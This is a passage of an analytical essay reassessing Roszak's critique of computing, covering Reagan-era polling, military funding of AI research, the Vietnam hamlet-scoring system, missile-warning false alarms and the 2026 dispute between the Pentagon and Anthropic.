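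The firm had as many as 300 staff and drew on nearly forty federal data banks open to the public. Its computer system, PINS, combined this material with the firm's own surveys. Towards the end of the campaign, interviewers telephoned between 500 and 1,000 randomly chosen voters every night, and the programs sorted voters into 108 demographic categories. The campaign could find out by morning how voters had reacted to a speech or an offhand remark, and could even track a "meanness factor".

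Roszak seems to have believed rather too much of this. Time's *Where the Polls Went Wrong*, published after the election, confirms the nightly interviews and adds that Wirthlin averaged the results over three days. Three nights of 500 interviews make 1,500, enough to measure a national race to within about two and a half points. But divided among 108 separate categories, they leave about 14 people in each, with a margin of error of around 26 points. The categories may have overlapped, which would have put more people in each. Even so, overnight readings of small groups must have been mostly noise, and Roszak, as a critic of computer folklore, might have questioned them.

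Wirthlin did get the main result right. According to Time, no published survey detected the Reagan landslide in advance, and only his operation did not show a close race. The difference from other polls caused near panic in the Reagan camp in mid-October, and he and his assistants spent three days rechecking their methods before deciding they were right. Roszak wrote that Wirthlin "succeeded in making Ronald Reagan president", but predicting the victory doesn't show that he caused it, and CBS News and The New York Times could not agree even on how much the hostage crisis in Iran had mattered.

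Roszak also complained that polling favours whoever can buy the best service. This was true for candidates who could not afford polling at all, since Time put the cost of a single interview at about $15, but it does not fit the 1980 race between Carter and Reagan. Carter lost even though his pollster, Patrick Caddell, ran up bills of some $2 million, while Wirthlin's operation for Reagan cost $1.3 million.

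His worry about debate still holds despite these corrections. The country faced a serious question, whether to build many more weapons, and the campaign treated it as a problem of tone. It gave voters who feared a war a softer phrase but no new argument, and the build-up went ahead after the election. A campaign that can test every phrase overnight has less need to persuade people, because it can find the words that already please them.

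A defender of polls could reply that Reagan had learned that the public did not want a war, which a politician ought to know. That is a good reply when the policy changes along with the wording. Reagan also did not always follow his polls. His campaign's research found that voters trusted spending cuts more than large tax cuts to fix the economy, yet he campaigned on a large tax cut and signed one in 1981. He still kept his pollster, Richard Wirthlin. The Hoover Institution's *Richard Wirthlin papers, 1967-2005* describes Wirthlin's work during Reagan's presidency as the most comprehensive programme of opinion research any president had undertaken.

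### More facts than anyone can digest

Governments have always lied and kept secrets. According to Steinberg, Roszak thought they had found a new way to deceive the public, by flooding it with more selected information than it can digest. He used "data glut" to mean a supply of facts so large that it hides the questions citizens need to judge. University of California Press, in its summary of the 1994 edition, calls these "basic questions of justice and purpose".

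In his review notes, John McCarthy could not tell whether Roszak was treating society as a person or had "mysterious but actual people in mind". He also did not see how even the president and Congress together could carry out a decision to increase or decrease the "flood of information".

He was right that nobody controls how many facts a country produces, though Roszak's metaphor suggested that somebody did. But a government controls its own publications, as the Reagan administration's cuts had shown, and it can answer an awkward question with a thousand pages. The cuts are also a problem for Roszak, because they left the citizens who lost those publications with too little official information.

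Any cure for data glut is risky. The journalist David Shenk took up the problem in the 1990s, after installing a machine in his Washington home that printed major speeches and every utterance from the White House. MIT Technology Review's *Data Smog* (1997) presents his argument that people now produce information faster than they can process it. Publishers Weekly's *Data Smog* lists getting government to limit the raw information it releases among the remedies in his book. Officials could use such limits to hide information.

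Roszak's remedy was to start with the issue and then turn to the information. In computer matching, for example, whether the state may use a tax record to check a benefits claim is a question about fairness and privacy, and a citizen can consider it before seeing any figures. If the debate begins with billions in projected savings, it is already about how to collect them. But the figures still matter. Someone who would accept the intrusion to recover $122 million might refuse it for a tenth of that, and it took GAO's auditors to show that many of the projected savings had little evidence behind them.

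The Kirkus Reviews critic similarly objected that data and ideas are different but not opposed. The reviewer disputed Roszak's claim that the "master ideas" of a liberal education rest on no information whatsoever. Roszak's examples included "Man is a rational animal", which the reviewer called a conclusion from observation, and "Jesus died for our sins", which the reviewer said rests on information in a scriptural text. The first example weakens Roszak's claim, but the reviewer's point about the second holds only if everything written down counts as information, which is the loose usage Roszak was complaining about. Roszak overstated his case by saying "no information", when he needed only the weaker claim that information cannot determine which questions people should ask.

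Officials remained enthusiastic about data despite these arguments. In *The Informational Sublime*, Iliadis (2014) applied Roszak's criticism to "Big Data" after a White House report announced that it "strengthens democracy". He contrasted this claim with the work of the political scientist Navid Hassanpour, who found that suddenly cutting off mass communication can help a revolt spread. Hassanpour also surveyed 740 Cairo residents about the Egyptian uprising. The most ardent protesters had relied on people they knew locally for news, while those who stayed away mostly used centralised outlets, including satellite television.

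Iliadis took these findings as evidence against the belief that social media foster democracy. The survey only weakly supports this conclusion, because satellite television is not a social medium. The decision to stay at home may also have come first, leaving people more time to watch television.

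## Military money and the delegation of decisions

Roszak feared that officials would let computers make decisions in war. When agencies and campaigns used files and polls to learn about people, officials still decided what to do with the results. He argued this in two parts of the chapter "In the Wrong Hands", "The War Machine" and "Machine à gouverner" (French for "governing machine"). He also objected to the influence of military money on research. According to Publishers Weekly, he charged that defence and industrial funds had poured into artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, and had exposed how poorly both fields coped with real-world problems.

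### Who paid for computer science

Much of the new money came through Strategic Computing, a programme begun in 1983 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the Pentagon's more speculative research. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA said it expected the first five years to cost about $600 million. It wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts, and it chose three military systems to demonstrate them. The Army would get an autonomous vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" for crews with more data than they could absorb, and the Navy a battle management system for its carrier groups.

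DARPA's main argument was that existing computers could not handle surprises. In a recent war, one side had a radar that followed aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to fool it. Four planes flew in together and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The logic of the fix was simple, but soldiers in the field had no way to enter it, and programmers at home needed several days to correct the software.

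Despite these military aims, only $48 million of the $295 million that DARPA planned to spend from 1984 to 1986, about a sixth, was for the three military systems. More than half was for general technology such as computer vision and faster processors, and another $79 million was for networks, research machines and other facilities. But DARPA had chosen the military systems to "pull" the rest of the research, so this small part of the budget could influence what the other researchers worked on.

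Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the effect on universities in a 1986 article for Computers and People. In 1976 the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, had paid for 69 per cent of basic research in academic computer science. By 1985 its share was about 31 per cent, well below the Defense Department's. Thompson found that military agencies directed more than half of basic and applied research combined.

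Military funding came with conditions. Researchers on Strategic Computing had to submit papers to their sponsor thirty, sixty or ninety days before publication. In 1981 DARPA asked universities to keep non-citizens away from its chip-design equipment. Caltech agreed, while Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused. One professor would not send a student's dissertation to Czechoslovakia, although it was officially classified "distribution unlimited", because he feared offending his military sponsor. Thompson admitted that computer scientists were reluctant to criticise the big military projects because criticism would cost their own field money, even though the projects would almost certainly not deliver what the Pentagon had promised Congress.

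Thompson had a stake in this, since Berkeley's theorists had just had their National Science Foundation grant cut by 15 per cent. Still, he gives good evidence for Roszak's view that military money shaped the field, especially what people chose to study and felt free to say.

Military money had also paid for much of what made computers useful to civilians. Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), lists computer graphics, time-sharing and the ARPANET among DARPA's earlier successes. Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once, and the ARPANET was the forerunner of the Internet. Jon Jacky, who campaigned against the military use of AI, acknowledges in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the agency had a central role in launching American computer science. The retired mainframe in which the Resource One activists placed their hopes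 was an SDS 940, a time-sharing machine that grew out of a Berkeley project with DARPA funding.

Thompson was too pessimistic about the ARPANET. He complained that the money was going into a military version of it, and he expected a "tower of Babel" of civilian computers that could not communicate. The National Science Foundation led government support for networking during the 1980s, much as he had wanted, and civilian networks adopted the ARPANET's protocols. Nobody tried giving a civilian agency DARPA's budget, but such an agency might have produced the same inventions without the restrictions on publishing.

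### What a billion dollars bought

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman began their history of the programme under contract to the agency, which later withdrew its support. Their verdict is mixed. The programme never achieved the general machine intelligence it had promised. Researchers could not find a method that reliably turned camera data into a coherent picture of a scene, and DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle. It also cancelled the pilot's associate, after getting some useful components from it.

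Other parts of Strategic Computing did better. The Navy got two working expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. Software for planning the movement of supplies was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that, by some accounts, it justified all the programme's spending on AI. Roland and Shiman nevertheless suspect that the programme was always "a triumph of packaging over substance".

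Roszak's remark about the limits of AI therefore still looked shrewd in 1993. It no longer does, because AI has since passed many of the limits he took as fixed. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through American cities, and computers translate, answer questions in ordinary language and write software. Most of these systems learn from very large amounts of data, whereas the expert systems of the 1980s depended on rules that people wrote. Roszak mistook the limits of that earlier approach, which military-funded work had exposed, for the limits of computers. He could still say that a machine has no convictions, but that is a different objection from saying it cannot solve practical problems.

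His charge that AI was a poor investment has therefore failed, since it depended on those limits. Thompson's evidence for his other charge about money, which does not rely on them, is as good as it was in 1986: a military sponsor influences which questions researchers ask.

### Villages on a printout

Roszak took his example of delegated judgement from the Vietnam War. In Steinberg's account, he wrote that computerised social science had come to play a part in deciding who lived and died, because a computer used stored data to identify villages as hostile and marked them for destruction. He was almost certainly describing the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the American military ran from 1967 to 1973. Young army officers spent thousands of working days collecting the information for its monthly reports.

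Dell and Querubin (2016), in *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm*, explain how the scoring worked. A Bayesian algorithm, which uses the rules of probability to combine evidence, turned the answers to 169 questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy into a continuous score from 1, "very insecure", to 5, "very secure". The computer rounded this score to the nearest whole number and, because computing capacity was short, did not save or print the exact figure. Air Force planners therefore saw a score of 2.49 as a 2 and a score of 2.51 as a 3. They were substantially more likely to bomb hamlets just below a rounding threshold than hamlets just above it.

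Roszak overstates the computer's role in the decision, because officers still chose the targets. The rating measured security rather than hostility, and a friendly village under frequent attack is also insecure. The Air Force also used the rating as only one factor in planning each week's missions, according to the Cato Institute's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*.

But the rounding supports his worry in a way he probably did not know about. An officer who saw a 2 on the printout could not tell that the hamlet was almost a 3, a difference he might have thought too small to justify bombing anyone. The line fell at 2.5 because of the usual rule for rounding numbers, not because any commander had judged it the right place.

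The accident later allowed Dell and Querubin to measure the effects of the bombing. Hamlets just above and just below a rounding point were much alike beforehand, so later differences between them were probably due to the bombs. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the military and political activity of the communist insurgency and weakened local government. If bombing made a hamlet less secure, its next score might fall and lead to more bombing, so the ratings could have been partly self-fulfilling.

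### Missile warning

Roszak extended the argument to nuclear warning, where commanders have much less time to correct a mistake. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman (1985), members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of military computing, had already made the technical case in *The "Strategic Computing Plan"*. They pointed out that American warning systems regularly gave false alarms. A moonrise caused one and a flock of geese another. In other cases, a failing chip inserted random numbers into a message about how many missiles were coming, and an operator mounted a training tape on the wrong drive. Each time, people with common sense had enough time to intervene.

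The Soviet Union had the same problem. In September 1983, a month before DARPA issued its plan, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false.

Ornstein and his colleagues did not expect AI to supply this kind of judgement. Someone giving a friend directions to a house does not have to mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend can use a lifetime of experience to deal with them. Nobody can list all of this knowledge in advance, and the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child, so an unexpected event could produce a bizarre response. This was a serious objection to DARPA's plan, because the agency wanted intelligent machines precisely to deal with unexpected events.

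The plan also discussed defence against nuclear missiles, where DARPA thought "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely. Ronald Reagan had proposed such a defence in March 1983. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", and one version would have used lasers in space to destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials admitted that the White House might not have time to decide and that a computer might have to. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running the robot R2-D2 for president. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden told Cooper that this answer had convinced him Cooper should not be running the programme.

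Edmund Berkeley, the editor of Computers and People, wrote that the missile defense computers would have to identify at least 5,000 missiles and decoys and fire at them within about twelve minutes, or roughly seven a second. The software would need eight million or more lines of code, and nobody could test the whole system under real conditions before a war. Danny Cohen, who chaired the official panel on the system's computing, told Congress that no fundamental principle ruled it out. Berkeley answered that in a chain of billions of links some were bound to fail. This is a good argument against a perfect shield, but a government might still want one that stopped half the missiles.

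The United States never built the system Reagan proposed. Many critics thought Strategic Computing was really meant to serve it, but Roland and Shiman found no evidence of this. Cooper distrusted the Strategic Defense Initiative and gave up $400 million to get it out of his agency.

Supporters of military AI thought it would make war less likely. DARPA argued that intelligent weapons would let the United States defend itself against larger forces, and so would "raise the threshold" for a major conflict. Better computers could also make command safer by distinguishing a moonrise from a missile attack, and a frightened president with a few minutes to decide is not very reliable either. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman accepted that in such a crisis there might be no reliable way to decide "with computers or with humans". Better warning makes everyone safer if governments use it to gain time for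 checking, but much of this benefit is lost if they use it to respond faster.

### The governing machine

The phrase *machine à gouverner* is older than any of these systems. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, used it in Le Monde on 28 December 1948, in an article about the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book, *Cybernetics*. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France. Dubarle nevertheless saw that the new machines would go beyond arithmetic to gather information and produce decisions, and he expected them to matter more than the atomic bomb. He imagined a single world city run by calculation. It would secure the statistical happiness of the masses through deliberate injustice, and would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

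Triclot reports that by the early 1960s Dubarle was himself attending a seminar on the mathematical study of political and strategic problems. Triclot argues that Dubarle's idea, without its nightmarish side, became one of the main ways of understanding the computer in France, as a tool for the rational management of organisations. Roszak would have recognised this view of the computer as technocracy.

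Wiener discussed Dubarle's article in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and adopted the phrase. He thought the machines of his day were far too crude to control people. He worried instead that some people would use them to control others, or would govern by methods as indifferent to human beings as if a machine had chosen them. He also warned that a machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, while one that can learn need not make the decisions its owners would have made or could accept. Anyone who passes responsibility to a machine, "whether it can learn or not", will still have to bear that responsibility, he argued.

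Steinberg thought Roszak's main achievement was to establish that politicians, who like to delegate decisions to computers, are responsible for the results, before they could blame a computer for a catastrophe. This argument does not depend on how clever computers are. An incompetent machine may kill people by mistake, which is a reason to keep it away from weapons. If the machine is very competent, a commander has more reason to stop checking its advice and will find it easier to say afterwards that anyone would have followed it. Progress in AI has therefore made Roszak's question of who is responsible more pressing.

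A reasonable objection is that if a computer distinguished soldiers from civilians better than a tired officer, insisting on the officer's judgement would lead to more deaths. Roszak's argument does not rule out using such a computer, as long as the person who decides to rely on it answers for the results.

### From the end of the Cold War to 2026

In the 1994 edition Roszak returned to the subject under the heading "The End of the War Machine?" The Soviet Union had broken up in 1991, and in 1993 the Clinton administration had replaced the Strategic Defense Initiative's office with one that had more modest aims. These events made what he had written in 1986 much less urgent. It was still sensible to phrase the heading as a question, because Russia and the United States kept missiles ready to launch at short notice. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for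 a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before they recognised the mistake.

The military's financial relationship with computing has changed more than the problem of delegating decisions. In 1986 Thompson estimated that well over half of American research and development in computing served military goals. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. The contracts were large by the standards of Strategic Computing, but small compared with what the companies were raising from investors or earning from other business. Roszak's account of military patronage does not describe this relationship well, because the Pentagon was now mainly a customer for a technology that private money had developed.

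A customer of that size can still put pressure on a supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend either use, but that a company could not dictate its operational decisions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

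Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This objection resembles the one that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made in the 1980s. It would weaken if the technology improved, but Roszak's concern about responsibility would remain. A Pentagon directive partly addresses that concern. Since 2012 it has required weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the planners who bombed hamlets in Vietnam based on rounded scores chose their targets themselves, so they would probably have met this standard.
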